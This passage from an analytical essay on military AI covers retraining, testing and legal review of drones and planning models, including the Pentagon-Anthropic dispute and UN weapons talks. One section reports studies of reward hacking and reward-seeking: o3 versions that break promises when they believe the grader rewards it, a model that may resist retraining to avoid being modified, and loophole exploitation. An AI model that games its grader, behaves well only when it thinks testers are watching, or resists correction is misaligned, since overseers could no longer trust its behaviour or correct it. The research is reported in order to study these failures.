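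Good behaviour learned in training can also spread to other situations. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on several wider tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The improvement extended to subjects left out of training, and the model also better resisted prompts designed to make it adopt a bad character. Their results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. An army may therefore be able to use this effect to its advantage, but it cannot yet rely on it.

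A drone's recognition model is much less prone to either effect. It has no general concept of honesty or harm that retraining on decoys could disturb, and the side effects of retraining it are wrong labels.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, the program or person that gives the reward is called the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the system's designers did not intend. The boat-racing program did this without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. It may still behave well, for instance by declining to cheat because it expects the grader to notice.

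This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since good behaviour looks the same whatever the reason for it. Højmark and colleagues tested for it in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that built up the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish:

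| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. A tester who checked only that condition would have judged it the more honest of the two versions.

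Each copy of the model learned that the grader and the leadership had opposite preferences, so the experiment can distinguish a model that tries to please the grader from one that assumes everyone wants the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also used preferences about trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

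The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that released models receive.

Newer models show related signs, however. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity. It found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being instructed to.

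Theorists are starting to explain when to expect training to produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward.

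An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the intuition. Suppose a habit gains one unit of strength from each task that rewards it, and a fraction of that strength carries over from every other task:

total gain on a task = 1 + carry-over × (number of tasks − 1)

If a tenth of any gain in thinking about the grader carries over to each other task, and a fiftieth of any gain in a task's own special skill does, the two gain equally when there is only one task. With 101 tasks, thinking about the grader gains 11 units on each task and the special skill gains 3. These numbers are illustrative. The toy model also assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average, and that getting better at one approach does not help the other, which its author calls probably unrealistic.

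If the prediction is right, armed forces face a trade-off when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. More varied training makes the model less likely to meet unfamiliar conditions, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. This trade-off does not apply to a recogniser trained on labelled pictures, which still benefits from variety.

Retraining is a less reliable way to direct a model that seeks reward. Suppose a headquarters wants its planning model to spare a clinic, and a grader deducts points from any plan that includes a strike within 500 metres of it. A model that has learned the purpose of this penalty will also avoid cutting the clinic's only road. A reward-seeking model may learn only what the grader measures, and propose a strike on the road 510 metres from the clinic. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training against bad behaviour may change only a model's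 beliefs about what graders reward in particular settings. A model might also aim for high grades to avoid being modified, and so resist the retraining that developers rely on to correct it.

Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead direct what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This prevented some cheating that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. So far the method has worked on small models with simple monitors.

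### Faults nobody has found

Retraining works best when people know what went wrong. If drones mistake a decoy for a target, for example, people can photograph the decoy, label the images, retrain the system, and check that the drones now ignore it. They can't collect examples of a fault that nobody has noticed, or test whether retraining has fixed it.

Training on broader data can prevent failures that no one has identified. It helped CLIP recognise objects at odd angles much better than an older recogniser did. Exercises can also reveal unknown faults before an enemy finds them, as the Marines did with their cardboard boxes. In that case, though, people had to find the fault before retraining could address it.

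Repeated retraining may never eliminate hidden faults, because each cycle can add some. Suppose a recogniser starts with 40, and each cycle finds and fixes a quarter of those remaining but introduces two new ones:

hidden faults after a cycle = 0.75 × hidden faults before it + 2

The number falls from 40 to 32, then 26, and eventually settles at 8, where each cycle fixes two and adds two. That is a large improvement, but the set of eight changes from month to month, so a crew cannot simply learn it.

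If the unit freezes the recogniser instead, the 40 faults stay, but the crew can discover them one by one and work around them. A frozen version with many known faults may therefore be easier to command than a retrained version with a few unknown ones, at least while conditions stay the same. Once the enemy changes its camouflage, the crew's knowledge of the faults also starts to go out of date.

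## Who tests and approves a changed system

A drone unit that collects footage of plywood decoy tanks on Monday may have a retrained recogniser by Thursday. Before the unit flies a drone with the new recogniser, someone has to decide whether the drone is still the weapon that lawyers and testers approved, and how much of the legal review and testing to repeat. Retraining can make the recogniser worse in some cases even when its overall score rises, so a higher score is not enough to decide either question.

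### When a changed weapon counts as a new one

The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state designs its own review process, and only a handful are publicly known to conduct reviews. The United States never joined the protocol, but its policy of reviewing weapons predates it.

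Article 36 does not define "new". States that conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if it has been modified in a legally significant way, and the ICRC does so if a modification alters the weapon's function. New weights are hard to classify by these standards because a drone that receives them looks the same, carries the same explosive and has the same job, but may attack different things.

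The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes the American review procedure. Military lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Retraining a recogniser will rarely change those answers, even if the new version mistakes some ambulances for tanks. The legal scholar William Boothby therefore argues that a review of an autonomous weapon should also cover the rules on choosing targets, which lawyers normally apply to the people who use a weapon.

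McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an army's sensors stop recognising them. The army may need to update its software within hours. Under US Army rules, soldiers who modify a weapon need a new legal review if they substantially change its intended use or expected effects. Training the software to recognise tanks with tyres seems to change neither, since a drone using it is still meant to attack tanks. The update could therefore go without a new legal review, even though the new version may have learned to treat tyres as a sign of a tank and may now attack a farm trailer stacked with old ones.

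Another approach is to skip the review only if an update makes a weapon better at the same task without making unlawful behavior more likely. That fits the purpose of a review better, but nobody can tell whether an update meets this condition without testing it, so lawyers would need test results before they could decide whether a legal review was necessary.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because the reviewer would have to foresee everything it might learn. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi reported in 2021 that support was growing for repeated checks while such a weapon is in use. But Article 36 reviews are supposed to come before use, and a weapon may act on newly learned behavior in combat before anyone checks it. Each check would therefore have to cover what the weapon does now and whatever it could plausibly learn before the next check. Engineers would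 then have to restrict what it can learn. For example, they might let it improve its aim at moving targets but never let it attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed.

Field learning also creates far more work for reviewers. If 50 weapons learn separately and lawyers check each one weekly, the lawyers do 2,600 checks a year. If engineers instead retrain one set of weights each month and copy it to all 50 weapons, the lawyers do 12 checks a year.

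Even 12 reviews may be too many for a slow office. A single division at Army headquarters normally does the reviews, and McKee and Colclough think it cannot keep pace with a war like the one in Ukraine. They suggest letting lawyers in combat units do a preliminary review, or having headquarters approve the basic system while a regional command approves later modifications. They also propose a headquarters board to fast-track urgent cases. They leave open when retraining a system on new enemy tactics should require a new review.

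A unit's lawyer knows the area but has no means of testing the drones, and works alongside a commander who wants them back by evening. Splitting testing and approval between headquarters and the region looks more promising for retrained weapons, as long as headquarters decides beforehand which tests every update must pass.

### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, addresses updates more directly than Article 36 does. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), treats the ability to retrain a weapon as a safety feature. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For weapons that need senior approval, tests must also show before fielding that engineers can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

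The directive also requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to check that critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. If an update adds a new operating state, such as a mode for searching after the radio link fails, they may have to test that state separately. A change to how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole weapon. These rules suit a cut-off timer better than recognition software, because the software can get worse at identifying ambulances even when every safety feature still works.

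The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. The directive doesn't define "substantially". A retrained target-recognition model may use the same algorithm with different weights, so lawyers could argue that nothing relevant has changed. They could also argue that a new enemy decoy is a new countermeasure, in which case the most urgent updates would need the slowest kind of approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

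Reviewers also check that the weapon can stay within the time and area that its commander intends, but the directive sets no maximum for either. A week-long mission could satisfy it if the commander intended one and the weapon could stay within the commander's limits.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this last category is unclear. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the swarm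 may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

An army can also turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without changing its software. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. If an army dropped that step, the drone would choose its own targets. The directive bars commanders from using a weapon this way without specific approval.

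President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 rules are the latest available to the public.

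The memorandum suggests what a new version of the directive might emphasise. It calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but doesn't list predictability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The 2023 directive comes closer to requiring predictability, because it says that weapons must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. If the revision dropped that phrase, a weapon could more easily be approved on the grounds that it can be corrected, even where nobody could correct it in time.

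### Three thousand clean trials

The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so take an illustrative one. An army wants to be 95 percent confident that a drone attacks the wrong thing on fewer than one flight in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n flights without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The army needs enough flights to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

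0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

A quick way to get the same answer is to divide 3 by the failure rate. The daily workload depends on how often the army replaces the weights:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Per day, new weights yearly | Per day, new weights every 30 days | Per day, new weights every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 1 | 10 | 100 |
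| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 82 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If each flight takes twenty minutes, 100 trials a day require more than 33 hours of flying a day. That is the lowest possible daily rate, because it spreads testing over all 30 days and finishes just as the next version arrives. To keep each version in service for 25 of its 30 days, testers would have to finish in five days, which would take 600 flights a day.

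A good drone may also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 flights. After one failure, the army needs about 4,750 flights in total to reach the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble the missions. Three thousand flights without a failure in summer are weak evidence of how the drone will perform in snow. An army that wants the same assurance separately for ten kinds of terrain and weather needs 30,000 flights.

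Simulation is the most obvious way to save flights. A computer can run thousands of simulated missions overnight and concentrate on rare conditions such as freezing fog, which a test range might see twice a year. But a simulator can reproduce only the causes of failure that its designers included:

real failure rate = rate from causes in the simulator + rate from causes left out

A million simulated flights without a failure would show that the failures the simulator can reproduce are very rare, but would put no limit on the rate of failures it leaves out. Suppose testers run 2,900 simulated flights and 100 real ones, all without failure. The real flights alone show only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. To use all 3,000 flights to claim a rate below one in 1,000, the testers have to trust that the simulator covers nearly everything that could go wrong, including new enemy tactics.

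Partial retesting can save more when an update is small. Suppose engineers run the old and new recognisers on a large store of recorded situations, which requires only computing time, and the two behave differently in 2 percent of them. In the other 98 percent, the new version cannot cause any failures that the old one did not:

added failure rate = share of situations where the versions differ × failure rate in those situations

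For the added failures to stay below one in 1,000, the failure rate in the situations where the versions differ must be below 5 percent (0.001 ÷ 0.02). By the same calculation as before, testers can show this if the system passes 59 trials chosen at random from those situations, about a fiftieth as many as in the full test.

This shortcut limits only the failures that an update adds, so somebody must have tested the old version thoroughly. The army still needs a full test from time to time, because twelve monthly updates that each add just under one failure in 1,000 could together add nearly twelve in 1,000. Recordings stop being useful once the new version steers the drone differently, because the camera would then have seen something else. The shortcut works best for a recogniser that labels pictures, and less well for software that flies the aircraft or writes plans.

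### A deadline of thirty days

The AI strategy the Pentagon adopted on January 9, 2026 requires the armed forces to field the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The requirement doesn't set a schedule for replacing models, and it concerns models like those in the Maven platform rather than the recogniser on a cheap drone. Testing, security checks and installation must all fit within those 30 days.

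When a language model writes military plans, agreeing on what counts as a failed plan is a bigger obstacle to testing than the number of trials. Jensen and colleagues could test models on thousands of prompts because the models chose from fixed options, which a program can score. A written plan needs a human judge. If an officer takes half an hour to assess one, 3,000 plans take 1,500 hours, or 50 hours a day for 30 days. Six or seven officers could do that work if they agreed on a definition of failure.

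Thirty days may therefore be enough for a model that summarises supply reports, where mistakes are fairly easy to define and correct. Thirty days is much harder to defend for a model that suggests targets. Suppliers test models before releasing them, but Anthropic's tests did not reveal that its models would seriously misbehave in the 2026 hacking exercises. There is also a case for moving quickly, because delay may keep in use a model that makes more mistakes than its replacement.

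The Pentagon has been shrinking the office that oversees operational testing while asking for speed. In May 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The armed services run most tests themselves, so the staff cut may not reduce the number of test flights, but it leaves fewer independent people to judge the results. Under the directive, this office also directs retesting after a system is changed.

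A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would, according to the Arms Control Association, write the directive's senior reviews into law and make the same office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as anticipated. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could reduce the testing burden, because testers could use problems from the field to decide where to look. The White House memorandum ordered officials to draw up standard test methods within 120 days and called for an AI test range if Congress pays for one.

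### The commander, the armed force or the supplier

The commander on the spot knows best what has changed and has the most urgent reason to respond. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The official also said that an operator has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09, but that overstates the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets on their own.

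A battalion cannot run 3,000 trials, however, so it makes sense for a central organisation to change weights and for commanders to change settings. Settings need limits too. If a commander lowers a drone's confidence threshold for attacking a tank from 0.9 to 0.7, the drone will miss fewer tanks but attack more things that are not tanks. Testers could approve a range of settings in advance for commanders to choose from.

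Suppliers have a different kind of power because they know their models best and can correct a flaw for every customer at once, but they also have commercial interests and principles of their own. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about how a supplier could use that power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the appeals court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180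 days.

Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but also said no company should dictate how they make operational decisions. In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during an operation if the company believed the military was crossing its limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that military decisions belong to the government and not to companies, but that today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public-sector business, told the court in a sworn declaration that once Claude was running on the military's closed networks, Anthropic had no access to it, could not alter it or switch it off, and could not install an update without the government's approval.

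If that is right, Anthropic could not have changed the model in the middle of an operation. It could still have shaped the next version during training, as any supplier can, and the 30-day deadline leaves the Pentagon little time to find out what is different. A limit written into a contract narrows what commanders may do, but it doesn't make the system less predictable, because they know the limit in advance and can plan around it. The Pentagon can still object on the separate ground that a company should not have the authority to set such limits.

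The two courts that have ruled considered separate legal designations and reached different results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems presented a national-security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The ruling did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review, the latest publicly known step. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association, objects that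 the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

The June memorandum is meant to settle who has control under future contracts. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) interprets it as a response to the dispute. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly changing a model that a staff has learned to use. However, it could also delay an urgent correction, and the memorandum does not define "materially".

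Part of this is easy to enforce. A program can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a file of weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the fingerprint. An armed force that keeps its own copy of the tested version's fingerprint can therefore check in seconds whether the weights in use are the ones it tested, but it can't use the fingerprint to predict how a new version will behave.

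Maven's switch from Claude to other models was a far bigger change than retraining. Yet Directive 3000.09 does not appear to require a senior review of the switch, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and Maven is used only to advise the people who order strikes. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Updates to software like Maven could then need the same approval as updates to a drone.

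## How much unpredictability international rules would allow

The Pentagon's directive binds only the Pentagon, but states have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons since 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the decision to hold these talks to 2013. States meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocol on mines set the deadlines for self-destruction. They disagree about how much unpredictability to allow in a weapon and whether a treaty should set the limit.

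Two cases help to test the proposals. In the first, a drone with frozen target-recognition software spends ten minutes searching open sea for warships, with no radio link after launch. In the second, a language-model agent spends a month planning strikes and keeps notes as it works, while an officer approves each strike.

### What a threshold would have to measure

A maximum error rate is the obvious threshold, but it treats very different operations alike. Suppose each system picks a wrong target one time in 100:

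expected wrong attacks = number of attacks × share that are wrong

The drone can attack only once, so the expected number of wrong attacks per mission is at most 0.01. If the agent proposes 20 strikes a day, it proposes 600 in a month, and at a 1% error rate an average of six are wrong. An officer who catches four out of five errors still lets through 1.2 a month on average. To match the drone without the officer's help, the agent could be wrong only once in 60,000 proposals.

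A time limit would not fix this by itself, because a fast enough system could launch 600 attacks in ten minutes. An error rate measured among warships and freighters may also be of little use for predicting how the drone would behave in a fishing ground.

The CCW already limits how many scattered mines may fail to disable themselves, and engineers can check this by leaving mines out and counting the failures. A treaty could set a similar limit for drones that fail to shut down on time. A limit on mistaken targets is much harder to write, because the treaty would need to specify the weather, the traffic and what the enemy is doing to fool the drone.

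### The ICRC's ban and limits

In 2021, the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its main reason is that such weapons are likely to strike civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. It also argues that commanders would have difficulty meeting their legal obligations.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow others, but limit their targets, how long they operate, the area they cover, and the scale of their use. It would keep them away from civilians and require human supervisors who can step in and switch them off. Because a weapon's surroundings can change, the limits on time and area are meant to let a person judge a specific attack.

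The ban's scope would depend mostly on what "explained" means. If it means explaining how the weights produce a given score, the ban would cover nearly every weapon with learned target recognition, including the drone at sea. If it means that the user can say what kinds of object will trigger an attack, and under what conditions, the drone could be allowed after thorough tests at sea.

The ICRC's recent statements favour the second reading. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, the ICRC's delegate agrees with several governments that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

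The drone would also satisfy most of the ICRC's limits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes warships among its examples of objects that are military by nature. These are safer targets for an autonomous weapon than objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the time a weapon strikes it, but a warship remains a military object. The missing radio link is a problem, however, because nobody can supervise the drone or call it back. Its short operating time of ten minutes would have to make up for that.

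The ban would not apply to the agent at all, because the agent is a decision-support system and an officer approves every strike. If the headquarters let the agent send orders directly to armed drones, the agent and the drones together would be an autonomous weapon system. Running that system for a month would almost certainly break the ICRC's limits, because on the first day nobody can judge an attack that the agent will choose on the twentieth.

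### What China calls unacceptable

China took a different approach in a 2022 working paper for the same talks. It described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
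- They learn by interacting with their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper does not make clear whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. One characteristic cannot be enough, because the first applies to every rifle. If all five are required, almost no weapons qualify. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal, and a manufacturer could take any other weapon out of the category by adding an off switch.

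The criterion about learning comes closest to a rule on unpredictability, but it covers only changes that happen in use. A recogniser that does not learn in use would pass even if it failed in snow and nobody had discovered the fault. The criterion also depends on what people expected. If a developer announces that a weapon might learn almost anything, it becomes hard for the weapon to exceed expectations, but its behaviour is no easier to predict.

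China also described acceptable weapons, which people can suspend at any time. The drone at sea does not meet that standard because it has no radio link. It is not clearly unacceptable either, since it does not learn and does not attack everything it sees. The planning agent learns from its notes, possibly in ways that surprise the staff, but they can switch it off at any time. China's criteria are therefore stricter about the simple drone than about the agent, whose behaviour is much harder to foresee.

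### Promising to notice and switch off

The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, called "governable", commits it to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO's 2021 AI strategy uses nearly the same wording, as does a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. None of these commitments is legally binding.

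Unlike the proposed rules on autonomous weapons, they cover military AI generally, including systems that only give advice, so they apply to the planning agent. Switching the agent off is easy, but detecting that something has gone wrong is harder. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials looked closely at the intelligence only when aircraft were already in the air. If the agent's plans favoured one kind of target slightly too much for a month, that might never cause an incident that anyone noticed.

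Both halves of the promise are difficult to keep for the drone. Without a link, no person can detect a mistake or disengage the drone, so its own software has to do both. If the software misidentifies a trawler with high confidence, it will not abort. The drone does shut down after ten minutes, which a government could cite in reply, but this happens on schedule, not in response to unintended behaviour.

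These commitments set no limit on unpredictability. They allow a system to behave in unforeseen ways as long as someone notices and can stop it. That condition is little help with a one-way drone, because its first mistake is to explode, and by then it is too late to intervene.

### States that think existing law is enough

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia's delegate saying that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia also argued that these weapons can reduce harm. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favours voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

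The legal part of this argument has some force, because the law of armed conflict already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A weapon that behaves at random in a town is therefore illegal even without a new treaty. Singapore, which does not oppose new text, pointed out in the United Nations debate that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Its delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Incoming missiles can arrive within seconds, leaving an air-defence crew no time to exercise judgement. Israel added that people can do this beforehand, when they design a system, set its parameters and plan the mission.

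Those arguments suit the drone at sea, because its crew can do most of their thinking before launch. They are less convincing for an agent that works for a month, because by the third week its proposals may have little to do with the plan someone approved at the start.

Existing law leaves each state to decide how much foresight is enough, which is the main weakness of relying on it. Two navies could test the same recogniser, find the same faults, and reach opposite conclusions about whether they may use it near fishing boats. Shared experience with artillery narrows such disagreements, but armies have little shared experience with learned systems. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

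### What the UN experts wrote, and what they took out

A body called the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible treaty text. Its mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December of that year, dealt with unpredictability in several ways:

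| Subject | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires |
| Time and scale | States should limit or restrict the scale of an operation, including duration, area, types of target and number of engagements |
| Learning in use | The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, including through real-time learning |
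| Deactivation | People should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it should disable itself, or both |
| Later changes | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects |

The draft sets no numerical limits. The ICRC's delegate said in the 2026 debate that the measures then under discussion set no maximum time or area either, and defended them as a minimum for that reason. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC and several states also wanted to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which the newer wording omitted. This reference is useful because limits on time and area alone do not restrict how often a system attacks, as the example of 600 strikes shows.

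The drone at sea easily fits the December draft because its mission is short, its weights are frozen, and the draft accepts a weapon that disables itself in place of one that a person can switch off. The draft leaves the remaining question, whether the user can anticipate the drone's effects, to existing law.

The draft would not cover the agent while an officer approves each strike, unless the approval step is easy to remove. On September 4, 2026, the group's chair said that its definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair added that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning an attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but inside it if they name only a class of objects and the system chooses among them. An agent that is connected to drones and told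 to destroy "artillery in this district" could therefore count as an autonomous weapon, even if staff currently approve each attack.

In that case the clause on learning becomes important, but it may not cover the agent's notes. The agent's weights never change, so a government could say that the agent does no real-time learning, even though new notes can change what it attacks. A better rule would cover any change that a system makes to its own later targeting, wherever it stores the change.

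By the summer of 2026 the draft had become more demanding. The ICRC's working paper says the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep those requirements and an assurance that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission.

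The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The final version drops all four of those requirements, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) by Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States, among others. It also drops references to design and development.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post investigation. Citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, the Post reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed for the deletions on the last day. They also removed a provision that people should review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each side brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Post noted that the current US directive has provisions similar to several of those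 removed. Washington may therefore object less to the requirements than to putting them in an international text, or it may intend to drop them from the directive too.

The report still requires some foresight. Presenting it a week later, the chair said that it requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A rule that the targeting software must be predictable gives engineers something to prove before they hand a weapon over, whereas a rule about anticipated effects can leave most of the work of predicting those effects to the commander, who may have received only an overall score of 95 percent.

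### What states decided in November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. By then, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited in Jurist. The UN General Assembly had already asked the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

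*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of talks. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold sharply criticizes the outcome, but Jurist reports the same result. The expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it is binding.

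The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have to write an instrument, but there is no agreement that it must prohibit anything. A binding limit on unpredictability under the CCW is at least two years away and would need the consent of the two states that worked to remove the word "predictable".

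Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to look for them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries could set a much stricter limit on unpredictability, but it would not bind some of the armed forces most likely to exceed that limit.

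### What an inspector could check

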